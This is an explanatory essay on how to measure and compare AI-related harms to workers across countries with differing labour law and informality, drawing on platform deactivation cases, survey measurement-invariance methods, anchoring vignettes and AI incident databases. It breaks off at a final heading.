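# Measuring AI's Harms to Workers Across Countries with Different Labour Conditions

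## What is being measured when AI harms workers, and why does the country matter?

Artificial intelligence harms workers in several ways. Employers use it to replace staff, set schedules and pay, rank job applicants and shut people out of the apps through which they earn a living. People who label data or screen content for AI systems are harmed in other ways. International organisations and regulators have begun to collect cases of such harm. The obvious next step is to compare countries, which requires a rubric, a fixed set of criteria and scoring rules that assessors apply to every case in the same way. But working life differs a great deal between countries, both in workers' legal rights and in what they can expect in practice, so a rubric that works well in one country may give a misleading score in another.

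When a platform's software closes a meal-delivery rider's account without explanation, the consequences for the rider depend on the country. In country A the law treats the rider as an employee, unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost income, and a tribunal hears the complaint. In country B most people work informally, outside the effective reach of labour law, and the rider has no insurance. Country C has statutes much like A's, but inspectors rarely visit and courts rarely act. Lawyers call the rules on paper *de jure* and what people actually experience *de facto*. C resembles A de jure, but a rider there may be hardly better off de facto than one in B.

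Real cases come close to these types without matching them exactly. Uber Eats cut off an Australian courier on 29 July 2025 after two customer complaints and gave the courier little information about them. According to Fair Work Mate's *2026 FWC 48* (2026), the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, found the deactivation unfair six months later, on 28 January 2026. A rich country can also resemble Country C. In California, Proposition 22 requires Uber to offer an appeals process to drivers it removes, but Wallace (2026), in *Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*, describes a lawsuit alleging that Uber ignored the requirement. One country can also fit two types at once. According to WageIndicator's case list, a labour court in Fortaleza, Brazil, recognised an iFood delivery rider as an employee in 2024, while the Federal Supreme Court was still considering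 a national rule.

### Kinds of harm

The most familiar harm is the loss of a job or income. In the Chinese city of Hangzhou, an employee named Zhou checked AI-generated sentences. Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026) reports that the company reassigned Zhou because of AI, cut the salary from 25,000 yuan to 15,000, and dismissed Zhou for refusing. Zhou won compensation at arbitration, and the courts then ruled the dismissal unlawful. According to OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), the judges did not accept the company's grounds as the kind of negative circumstance that permits a termination.

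The rider's case involves algorithmic management, which means software that assigns, monitors, pays, rates or dismisses workers. The nearest documented case began in France in 2020, when a human rights association complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. An Uber spokesperson quoted in Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* said the company would appeal and that its policies include human review.

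Workers can also suffer psychological strain without losing pay. In Australia, the Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs and use an AI "voice bot" instead. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the bank later withdrew the cuts. The Finance Sector Union, which had taken the bank to the Fair Work Commission, said that call volumes had been rising and that staff, some with decades at the bank, had feared they could not pay their bills. A count of dismissals would not include that distress. Physical injury poses a different problem because the software is seldom the immediate cause. Ittimani (2026), in *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*, describes an Australian driver who was assaulted by passengers and says Uber's response made things worse. An assessor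 would have to decide how much of that harm, if any, to attribute to the platform's systems.

Software can discriminate against workers both when it ranks job applicants and after they are hired. In Italy, three unions took the delivery company Deliveroo to court over "Frank", the algorithm it used to allocate work to its riders. Claudia Marà describes the ruling, in which the Court of Bologna found the system of rider reputations behind the algorithm discriminatory. A hiring tool that scored applicants in a similar way would raise the same question, but rejected applicants usually have no colleagues or union and don't know their scores.

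The remaining group is the people whose labour goes into AI systems, who label training data, check outputs and moderate content. Zhou was one of them, so the Hangzhou case fits under two headings, and a rubric needs a rule to avoid counting it twice. Caixin Global also mentions a Beijing worker named Liu, who lost a manual data job to AI and won compensation. Both disputes concerned dismissal from a job in a city where a court would hear the claim. Other data workers find tasks through online platforms, as riders do, and content moderators face the further hazard of having to view disturbing material.

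### What counts as an incident

The most widely used terms for such events come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm. If the software closes the rider's account and the income stops, that may count as an incident. If the platform has installed the software but it has not yet closed any accounts, the installation is at most a hazard.

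Whether the closed account qualifies depends on the harms listed with the definition. These are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, and violations of human rights or "a breach of obligations under the applicable law" protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Lost income is not listed separately. An assessor could argue that it is harm to property, or that the missing explanation violates a human right. It would be easiest to argue a breach of applicable law, but that law is what differs between A, B and C.

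The OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor, a running collection of news reports, treated the French and Dutch case this way. Its entry, *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026), classes the case as an incident because the regulator had found a violation of European data protection law. If the same software had closed the same accounts in a country without such a law, there would not have been that reason to class it as an incident.

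Scoring a country requires indicators as well as a definition. An indicator is an observable quantity that stands in for something that cannot be observed directly. For example, account closures per thousand riders could be an indicator of harm from algorithmic management, and the share of riders with unemployment insurance could be an indicator of how well a country cushions that harm. A composite index weights several indicators and combines them into a single score. The United Nations publishes a similar score for labour rights, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher is worse. UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* puts the world at 4.83 in 2024. The change since 2015 depends heavily on how countries are weighted. The score worsened by 6.4 per cent with countries weighted by the size of their labour force, and by 12.9 per cent with every country counted equally.

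### Informal employment

Informality is the main difference between country B and country A. The current international definition dates from 2023, when the 21st International Conference of Labour Statisticians, a meeting under the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, revised it. People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment* summarises informal employment as work that labour law, taxation and social protection do not effectively cover, "either in law or in practice". Because the definition includes "in practice", a rider in country C whose statutory rights exist only on paper can also count as informal.

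The UN Statistics Division reports that 57.9 per cent of the world's workers held informal jobs in 2025, a share that has barely changed since 2015. In the least developed countries and in sub-Saharan Africa, the share was nearly nine in ten. Macao News' *Global employment outlook marred by stalled progress and looming risks* gives the shares by income group from the ILO's 2026 report, which estimates that there are about 2.1 billion informal workers. The older figures below, which include high-income countries, come from a 2023 ILO update based mainly on 2019 data, as WIEGO's *Counting the World's Informal Workers* explains.

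| Countries by income | Informal share, ILO 2026 report | Informal share, mostly 2019 data | Urban jobs only, mostly 2019 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.2% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| Lower-middle | 83.4% | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Upper-middle | 53% | 49.7% | 37.6% |
| High | – | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The first two columns of figures are not a reliable trend, because the ILO revises its estimates as new surveys arrive and countries move between income groups. Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) adds that the national figures may not be fully comparable, and that data under the newer definitions are not fully consistent with data under the older ones. So the statistic an assessor would use first to adjust for differences between countries has a comparability problem itself. The last column is probably the most useful for the rider, since meal delivery is mostly city work.

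The averages also combine different kinds of workers. WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for informal workers, reports that 62.6 per cent of informal workers in high-income countries are employees. In low-income countries, only 15.5 per cent are employees and 55.5 per cent work on their own account, so many informal workers in a poor country have no boss whom software could replace. Riders are an exception almost everywhere. Platforms often treat them as contractors although they depend on the platform for their customers and pay, and People Matters reports that informality among such dependent contractors approaches 100 per cent in many countries. Riders for a large, registered company can therefore be informal workers, even in a rich country.

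### Four differences between the same closed accounts

Even if the platform runs identical software in A, B and C, the frequency of the harm can differ. If A's law requires a person to check each closure, fewer riders there will lose their accounts by mistake. The number of people the software manages will also differ, and estimates of it are poor. The World Bank estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million app-based gig workers worldwide, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers*. That range alone makes a worldwide rate of closures per worker uncertain by a factor of nearly three, even if nobody disputes the count of closures.

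Measurement also depends on whether anyone records the harm. In A the rider files a claim and the tribunal publishes a decision. In B there may be no office that takes claims, and in C the rider may not file because they expect nothing good to come of it. In New York City the authorities investigated and reportedly found that Uber Eats had subjected more than 10,000 workers to allegedly unfair deactivations between December 2023 and September 2024, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Delivery migrant workers incl. from Bangladesh, Türkiye allegedly subjected to deactivations*. Records can also assign a harm to the wrong country. The OECD's entry on the Uber fine places the suspensions in the Netherlands, although the complaint behind it came from France, and a count of incidents by country would repeat the mistake.

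The same closure also hurts riders by different amounts. In an invented example, the rider earns 100 a week and needs six weeks to find equivalent work. In A, insurance pays 60 a week, so the rider loses 240. In B, the rider loses the full 600 and may have no savings. Macao News reports that nearly 68 per cent of workers in low-income countries live in extreme or moderate poverty. But if B's rider joins a rival app after a week, the loss is 100, which is less than the rider in A loses. Finding out which outcome is typical requires data on what riders do after a closure.

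Finally, whether the closure breaks a rule depends on the country. In A it does, and the tribunal can rule that it does. B may have no such rule, and C has one that nobody applies. Comparing countries can also miss differences in rules within them. Seattle, for example, has its own law on how platforms may remove delivery workers. *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused to block the law in March 2026. The ILO adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026 that may in time bring national rules closer together, though it binds only the countries that ratify it.

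A country can rank high on one of these four quantities and low on another. Riders in B might lose their accounts most often and lose the most money as a result, yet have no recorded breaches. Ranking the three countries by recorded breaches would then make B look the safest and A the most dangerous, largely because A has a functioning tribunal.

### Who wants the comparison

Regulators want to measure harm so they can decide where to look first. The OECD hopes its monitor will help identify the AI applications that need regulatory attention, and it wants authorities in different countries to work from the same reference points. But it lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards fall within its scope, which makes the definitions easier to adopt and the resulting counts harder to compare. A regulator with a limited number of inspectors most needs to know how often harm occurs,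 and a count of recorded cases is a poor guide to that.

The ILO and the UN already track labour conditions by country, and a donor or agency that pays for social protection would need to know how much a person loses when their account is closed. To decide where to bring a test case, unions need to know which countries have a rule that covers the rider and a court that will enforce it, both of which the three unions in Bologna had.

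Companies also have reasons to compare countries. If a platform sees far more wrongful account closures in one country than in another, despite using identical software, it can investigate whether fraud checks that work in one city fail in another or whether customers in the two countries rate riders differently, and it can decide where to put human reviewers. Only the platform has a log of every account it has closed in A, B and C.

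## When are scores from two countries comparable?

If the platform published its log of closed accounts for A, B and C, the entries would all have the same format, but the three totals might not measure the same harm. In A, a closed account ends an employment contract. In B, the app may be one of three on the rider's phone, and the rider may be working again by the evening. Political scientists and psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone counted AI harms. Political scientists worried mostly about whether a term means the same thing in each country, and psychologists about whether a score does. A rubric for AI harm has to address both.

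### What counts as a dismissal

Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, criticized researchers for making Western political terms fit the whole world by letting their meanings become vague, which Sartori called conceptual stretching. A general word has an extension, the set of things it applies to, and an intension, the properties a thing must have for the word to apply. A researcher can make a word cover more cases by dropping one of these properties and saying which. In conceptual stretching, researchers apply the word to more cases without deciding which properties to drop.

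Sartori described the careful way to extend a concept to more countries as climbing a ladder of abstraction, and borrowed an example from the sociologist Neil Smelser. "Civil service" is useless for describing a society without a formal state. "Administration" applies to more societies but keeps some associations with bureaucracy. "Staff" assumes the least and applies almost anywhere.

"Dismissal" needs the same treatment. In country A it means that an employer ends an employment contract. If riders in country B have no such contract, B will score zero on a rubric that counts dismissals, however many rider accounts the software closes. An assessor could instead use a broader category, removal from work, which applies when someone who controls a person's access to paid work cuts it off, with or without a contract. This covers the rider, a day labourer whom a foreman stops calling, and a home-based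 sewer who gets no more pieces from the middleman. A still broader category would count any loss of earnings from work, even if nobody controlled the person's access to it. That would include a street vendor whose customers now order through an app.

Scores should cover a vendor who loses trade to an app, because so many informal workers in poor countries work for themselves. But a definition broad enough to include the vendor is harder to apply. Nobody made a decision about the vendor, so the assessor has to work out how much of the lost trade is due to the app and how much to, say, a new supermarket nearby. It is probably better to count removals and lost earnings separately than to count both as "dismissal".

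Sartori judged whether a concept was too broad by asking what it excludes. Political scientists had used "group" so broadly that everything they studied counted as one, so no observation could count against a theory of groups. "Harm to livelihoods from AI" would have the same problem if it included every worker who feels uneasy about the future.

### Different questions for the same thing

The same question can measure different things in different countries. If a survey asks riders whether anyone dismissed them in the past twelve months, a rider in country B whose account was closed may truthfully answer no. Different questions can also measure the same thing. Nie, Powell and Prewitt (1969) compared political participation in five countries and counted party membership in four of them. In the United States, where membership has a different form and meaning, they counted work on election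 campaigns instead. Methodologists would call campaign work a functional equivalent of party membership, meaning that it plays the same part in its own setting. They would call a measure that changes with the country a context-specific indicator.

Locke and Thelen (1995) argued that pressure for economic restructuring causes conflict over different issues in different countries, such as wages in one and staffing or working hours in another. A researcher who looked only at wage disputes would therefore underestimate conflict in some countries. Likewise, an assessor who looks only for job losses from AI could miss the harm in a country where employers keep their staff but use software to lengthen shifts.

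If assessors can choose a different indicator for each country, they need a rule that stops them from choosing whichever gives the answer they expect. Przeworski and Teune proposed one in *Equivalence in Cross-National Research* (1966). Their scale combines indicators that are identical in every country with indicators specific to each, and it includes a national indicator only if that indicator correlates with the shared ones. For removal from work, the shared indicators might be the number of weeks without pay in the past year and whether the worker chose to stop. Country A's own indicator might be a notice of termination, and country B's a closed account. If riders in B with closed accounts also report more weeks without pay, the closed account belongs on B's scale. If they don't, because most of them switch apps the same day, it doesn't belong there, regardless of what a closed account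 means in A.

Przeworski and Teune, as quoted in Janda's *Political Parties* (1980), made "similarity of the structure of indicators" the criterion for equivalence. Janda's own large and careful survey examined how its indicators related to one another but did not address conceptual equivalence across cultures. *A note on measuring political participation in comparative research* applied the method to a large set of indicators and found further support for preferring it to identical questions. But correlations only show whether indicators rise and fall together within each country. Two countries can have the same pattern of correlations even if every answer in one is a full point higher for reasons unrelated to what the question measures.

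### From a worker's experience to a number

Catching that extra point requires a model of how an answer comes about. Let *x* be a worker's answer, from 1 to 5, to the question of how closely software watches them at work. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of things like ability and attitude, assume that

*x* = τ + λη + ε

where η (eta) is how closely the software really watches the worker, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ (lambda) is the amount by which the answer rises when η rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the answer to expect when η is zero, and ε (epsilon) is random error that averages out to zero. Nothing forces τ and λ to be the same in every country.

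In an invented example with two new countries, X and Y, λ is 0.5 in both, while τ is 1 in X and 2 in Y, perhaps because workers in Y use stronger language about their employers. True monitoring averages 4 in X and 3 in Y. The average answer is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 in X and 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 in Y. Y therefore scores higher on the survey, although software monitors workers more closely in X.

Differential item functioning occurs when people with the same η, the thing being measured, give systematically different answers because they belong to different groups. In an example from *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, what a Yemeni calls a "moderate economy" may look like destitution to a Kuwaiti. Measurement invariance, the opposite property, means that an instrument relates to η in the same way in every group. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of invariance.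 *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which analyses a values scale in the European Social Survey, lists them in order of strictness.

| Level | What must match between countries | What an assessor may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which underlying quantity | Structure: whether "monitoring" hangs together as one thing in both |
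| Metric | Also λ, for every question | Relationships: how much sleep workers lose as monitoring increases |
| Scalar | Also τ, for every question | Average levels: where monitoring is closer |

A little algebra explains the difference between the last two rows. If *z* is another variable, such as lost sleep, and the error is unrelated to it, then cov(*x*, *z*) = λ cov(η, *z*). The constant τ drops out, so equal loadings are enough to compare relationships, provided *z* itself is comparable. The constant also drops out of a gap between two groups in the same country if both groups use the scale alike. An assessor could therefore compare the gap between riders and other workers in X with the same gap in Y under metric invariance alone. Ranking the two countries requires more, because the average answer is τ + λ times the average of η, which still includes τ.

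To test for invariance, researchers fit the model to all the countries at once, force the loadings to be equal, and check whether the model fits the answers noticeably worse. Then they do the same with the intercepts, or with the thresholds between answer categories if there are only a few categories. The test needs several questions about the same quantity, so it can't be used on a rubric that gives each case a single score from 1 to 5.

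*Advancing Comparative Research* (Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers running these tests across cultures have often had to reject invariance. One of its examples is Katharina Meitinger's study of a question about pride in one's country's social security system. The question failed the invariance test, and when Meitinger asked respondents online what they had in mind, the meaning of "social security system" differed systematically between countries. A question about how well social security protects riders whose accounts are closed could fail in the same way.

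*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) examines how much a failure of invariance matters in practice. It reanalyses a survey in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions answered twelve questions about how far they trust scientists. Configural and metric invariance held, but scalar invariance did not. Yang and Ma then estimated country averages using alignment, a method that tolerates some differences in λ and τ. Alignment gave acceptable results for only two of the survey's four dimensions of trust. The new ranking correlated with the old at 0.971, but 62 of the 68 countries and regions changed position, by a median of three places and at most fifteen.

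Most of that movement came from dropping two dimensions, not from correcting for differences in how people answer. When Yang and Ma compared aligned and unaligned scores on the two dimensions they had kept, 36 places moved, by a median of one position, and the correlation was 0.995. Readers of a ranking like this can rely on the difference between the top and the bottom but should ignore the difference between 20th and 23rd place. It is unknown whether AI harm scores would be as stable, since legal protection and informal work could affect answers more than attitudes to scientists do.

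### When only some questions match

When a scale fails the scalar test, researchers often settle for partial invariance. They choose some questions as anchors, hold the parameters of those questions equal across countries, and let the parameters of the rest differ. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) follows Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén, who argued in 1989 that this is sufficient for comparing group averages. The anchors fix a common scale, so differences in the other questions' parameters no longer distort the comparison.

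The weak point is the choice of anchors, the questions assumed to work the same way in both countries. Suppose three questions about monitoring have a loading of 1 in both countries, and the average answer in Y is higher by 0.2 on two of them and by 1.0 on the third. If the first two are the anchors, monitoring is closer by 0.2 units in Y than in the other country, and the third question overstates the gap. If the third is the anchor, the gap is 1.0 units and the other two understate it. Most analysts would trust the two that agree, which is sensible if faulty questions are rare. But two questions can agree because they share a fault, such as a translation of "monitoring" that sounds harmless in one of the languages.

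A more serious problem is that the test for scalar invariance can't detect a bias common to all the questions. If workers in Y rate everything higher, by an amount *c* on the underlying scale, every intercept in Y rises by λ*c*. The answers look exactly as they would if monitoring really were *c* units closer in Y, so the test passes. Leitgöb and colleagues therefore treat these models as a way to expose misfit, since a good fit can't prove that the assumptions hold.

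Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that the field uses the wrong standard for comparability and overstates the problem of non-invariance. Their mathematical argument, repeated in *Against the Mainstream*, is that non-invariance can be an artefact of scales with fixed end points. If nearly everyone in a country answers 4 or 5, the answers have little room to vary, so the statistics can indicate non-invariance even where people understand the questions in the same way. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong.

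In *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) traced measurement invariance standards to worries about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals, and argued that comparisons between cultures rarely need them. Sterner and Goretzko (2026) agreed in *The mismeasure of comparability* that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison, but questioned whether correlating country scores with outside indices is an adequate replacement. Their doubt seems well placed for AI harm. The available indices mostly measure labour rights and institutions, and a country that under-reports its labour violations will probably under-report AI harms as well. The two scores would then agree because of the under-reporting, whether or not the AI harm score is accurate.

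Part of the dispute over invariance tests concerns whether a measure is reflective or formative. In a reflective measure, the indicators are effects of one underlying thing. Answers to five questions about monitoring should rise and fall together because monitoring drives them all. In a formative measure, the indicators make up the thing, as income, occupation and education together make up socioeconomic status. A national score built from lost jobs, injuries and discrimination is formative. A country can have many injuries and few lost jobs even if both are measured correctly, so the correlations that invariance tests depend on need not exist. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend checking formative measures against outside criteria that the construct ought to influence. Assessors can therefore learn little about a composite index of AI harm from an invariance test, but they can still test a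 component such as monitoring if they measure it with several questions.

### Anchoring vignettes

Correcting a bias that affects every question requires information from outside those questions. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, get it by asking respondents to rate themselves and also fictional people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, any difference in how two countries' respondents rate the fictional people comes from how they use the scale, and the researcher can subtract it from their ratings of themselves.

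An example from Amartya Sen shows why self-reports need correcting before they are compared across places. The Indian state of Kerala has the country's highest literacy and longevity, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with poor medical and educational facilities, reports among the least illness. The United States reports more than Kerala. Judged by self-reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three. Reported harm to workers could easily follow the same pattern, since people who know their rights and expect decent treatment are more likely to recognise and report mistreatment.

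The best-known test compared China and Mexico on political efficacy, how much say people feel they have in getting the government to deal with their concerns. Its five vignettes each described someone without clean drinking water. Alison, who ranked highest in political efficacy, has neighbours who back an opposition candidate who is about to win. Moses, who ranked lowest, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares and suffers in silence. Respondents rated themselves and the five characters on the same scale, from no say at all to unlimited say. The June 2002 survey had 430 respondents in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones.

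In their raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans, who had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office. Adjusting the answers using the vignettes reversed the result. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes. In a model controlling for age, sex and education, the coefficient for living in China was 0.670 without the vignettes (standard error 0.082) and −0.364 with them (standard error 0.090), on a scale where one unit is one standard deviation. The Chinese respondents had less say than the Mexicans but reported more because they needed less of it before they would call it "a little".

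The correction is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a mild vignette about monitoring describes a worker whose app records when each shift starts and ends, and a severe one describes a worker whose app tracks every movement and cuts pay for each pause. One worker in country X and one in country Y rate both vignettes and their own monitoring on a scale where 5 is the strictest.

| | Own monitoring | Mild vignette | Severe vignette | Corrected position |
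|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in X | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Worker in Y | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The corrected scale has five steps: 1 for a self-rating below the mild vignette, 2 for one equal to it, 3 for one between the two vignettes, 4 for one equal to the severe vignette and 5 for one above it. In general, *J* vignettes give 2*J* + 1 steps. The worker in X rated themselves the same as the severe vignette, so they score 4. The worker in Y rated themselves the same as the mild one, so they score 2. The worker in X is therefore worse off, even though their raw score was lower, 2 against 4.

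The steps only show order, so 4 does not mean twice as strict as 2. The method also fails for some answers. For example, if the worker in Y had rated everything 5, the corrected position could be 2, 3 or 4. Vignettes are most useful when they are close to respondents' own situations. King and colleagues found that the first two or three well-chosen vignettes provide much of the benefit.

### What the vignettes assume

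The anchoring vignette method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a person uses the scale the same way to rate themselves and the fictional characters. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error.

The China–Mexico survey offers modest support for the second. The model could have put the five characters in any order, and it put them in the order the researchers intended, though the top two were close, at 1.284 and 1.196. The reversal of the two countries is weaker evidence, because there was no independent measure of political efficacy to check it against. King and colleagues judged the corrected answer right because it matched what they already knew about elections in the two countries.

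Their study of eyesight is a better check. Respondents in China and Slovakia rated how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and a random half also took an eye-chart test, which showed clearly worse vision in China. The self-ratings showed practically no difference without vignettes (−0.013, standard error 0.053), but with vignettes they showed a gap in the right direction (−0.463, same standard error). But eyesight is an easier case than monitoring or unfair treatment, because people more or less agree on what seeing well means.

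King and colleagues considered using a vignette about a person healthy enough to run 20 kilometres. In pretests in sub-Saharan Africa, some people thought that anyone who would even consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run five. Vignettes about monitoring can fail in the same way. A rider in a city where robbers target couriers may see constant location tracking as protection, while a rider elsewhere sees it as control. The vignette then means different things to the two riders, and using it to correct their scores would add an error where there may have been none.

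Response consistency is probably the weaker of the two assumptions in research on work. Workers who suspect that their employer will see the answers have a reason to play down their own monitoring but not a fictional person's. The corrected score would then be too low where workers are most afraid. Merging the two ratings into one question that asks whether the respondent is better or worse off than the character doesn't solve the problem. Hopkins and King tried that in survey experiments, and *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* reports that the answers were inconsistent and less informative.

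### When experts or language models do the rating

Many schemes for scoring AI harm would have trained coders or a language model read case files instead of surveying workers. V-Dem, a project in which country experts rate political institutions, already gives its coders vignettes, and the same logic applies to case files, because everyone still rates the same fictional case. Since workers don't rate themselves, response consistency here means that a coder applies the same standard to fictional and real files. This can be hard, because a vignette holds everything the coder needs, while the real file on a rider in B may be four lines from a local newspaper, and the coder fills the gaps with whatever they believe about B. Vignettes with the same gaps as real files would match them more closely.

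Coders also bring assumptions from their own countries. When they read that a rider lost an account, a coder from A may assume the rider has unemployment insurance and a coder from B will not, so the two rate different harms from the same sentence. Vignettes can prevent this by stating how many weeks the rider went without work, how much income they lost, and whether any insurance paid out. Correcting the scale cannot establish how severe a given loss is in each country.

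If one language model rates every file, differences between coders disappear, but the model may still score the same facts differently when the file is in Portuguese or mentions Lagos instead of Lyon. To test for this, assessors can take a vignette that states the consequences for the worker, translate it, change only the place names and currency, and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the model applies different standards to different countries. If the vignette left out the consequences, a higher score for Lagos might reflect a correct guess that a rider there has no insurance, and assessors could not tell that from bias.

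A model can easily rate hundreds of vignettes alongside the real cases. Assessors would need to have it rate the vignettes again whenever the developer changes it, because a shift in its standards would otherwise look like a change in a country's treatment of workers. They should also keep some vignettes unpublished, in case the model has learned the expected ratings from its training data. The evidence from China and Slovakia concerns people rating their own sight, so assessors would need an objective measure of harm to workers to replace the eye chart. For A, they could use tribunal files that record how long a worker went without pay, but B would have few such files or none.

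## Do more recorded AI incidents mean more harm?

An assessor with no tribunal files from country B will probably turn to public databases of AI incidents. A case enters one of these databases only if somebody notices the harm, blames it on software and makes it public. An editor or a classifier must then pick it up. Each step is easier in some countries than in others. A country can therefore have more records because AI does more harm there, because more people there work with AI, or because its harms are easier to find.

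### How cases get into the databases

The largest collection, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, relies on news coverage and language models. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. About 1,000 events a day carry an AI-related tag. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then sort each article the same way, and the event takes the most common label. Another model uses three of the event's articles to fill in details such as the country and the affected groups.

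*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in mid-2026. By early December the OECD gave a combined total of about 19,533, roughly 5,000 more. But incidents and hazards had fallen as a share of all AI news.

Whether a worker's case counts as an incident depends on how the model applies the definition. The OECD's entry for one event in which AI replaced workers labels it an "incident", with a generated explanation that cites violated labour rights and harm to communities. A different model, or a news story that did not mention labour rights, might have led to a different label.

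The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Contributors submit articles, court filings and social media posts, and editors decide what to admit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, and leave out hypothetical risks and routine inconvenience. The guide lists financial loss as a harm, so B's rider wouldn't need to show that the platform broke a law.

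The AIID held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and McGregor (2026) counted 6,173 supporting reports in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024.

AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", also takes submissions from the public but has a wider scope. On its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, it invites reports of controversies as well as harms, and says it is particularly interested in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. It asks for submitters' real names but promises confidentiality. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 entries in May 2024.

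The databases also divide events differently. If a rider loses an account in January, sues in March and wins in June, AIID editors should attach all the coverage to one incident. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later ones are likely to become separate events. By contrast, New York's finding of more than 10,000 allegedly unfair deactivations could be a single record in either database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 come from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These numbers exclude duplicates, so they aren't each database's full holdings, but assessors who each used a different database would get very different totals.

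### Six stages between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe how incidents reach a database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Harm to an informal rider in B could be filtered out at any of them.

Detection may fail because a rider whose account has been closed sees the same error that the app shows when the phone has no signal. A rider who uses three apps may stop opening this one. If the rider does learn that the account is closed, attribution requires someone to recognise that software closed it, and the rider may blame a customer instead. A home-based sewer whose middleman now places orders on the advice of a forecasting app will probably never learn that the app exists, so the case is unlikely to be recorded.

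In A, a dismissal produces a letter, an insurance claim and perhaps a tribunal file. In B, the only evidence may be a chat with customer support, stored in an account the rider can no longer open. Somebody then has to disclose what happened, but the rider may have no union or lawyer and may not want to annoy the only other platform operating locally. Even if a local radio station covers the dismissal, the OECD's news monitor may miss it, and nobody may submit it to the AIID. If the monitor does pick it up, the case may still fall outside the OECD's definition, since B may have no labour law for the platform to breach.

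Losses at the six stages multiply. Each percentage in the invented figures below is the share of cases that pass a stage, out of those that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can detect the harm | 90% | 70% |
| Someone attributes it to software | 80% | 50% |
| A record exists and survives | 90% | 40% |
| Someone discloses it | 70% | 30% |
| The database captures the report | 75% | 60% |
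| The report fits the definition | 90% | 80% |
| Share of all harms that end up in the database | about 30% | about 2% |

A's pass rate is at most two and a half times B's at any stage, but a harm in A is about 15 times as likely to end up in the database. The figures suggest that helping riders in B keep and disclose evidence would be most useful. If they could do this as easily as riders in A, B's total would rise from 2.0 to nearly 11 per cent. Better translation and wider news searches are worthwhile, but they can't recover cases that nobody wrote down, and even if the database captured every report disclosed in B, the total would rise only to 3.4 per cent.

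### Where the records come from

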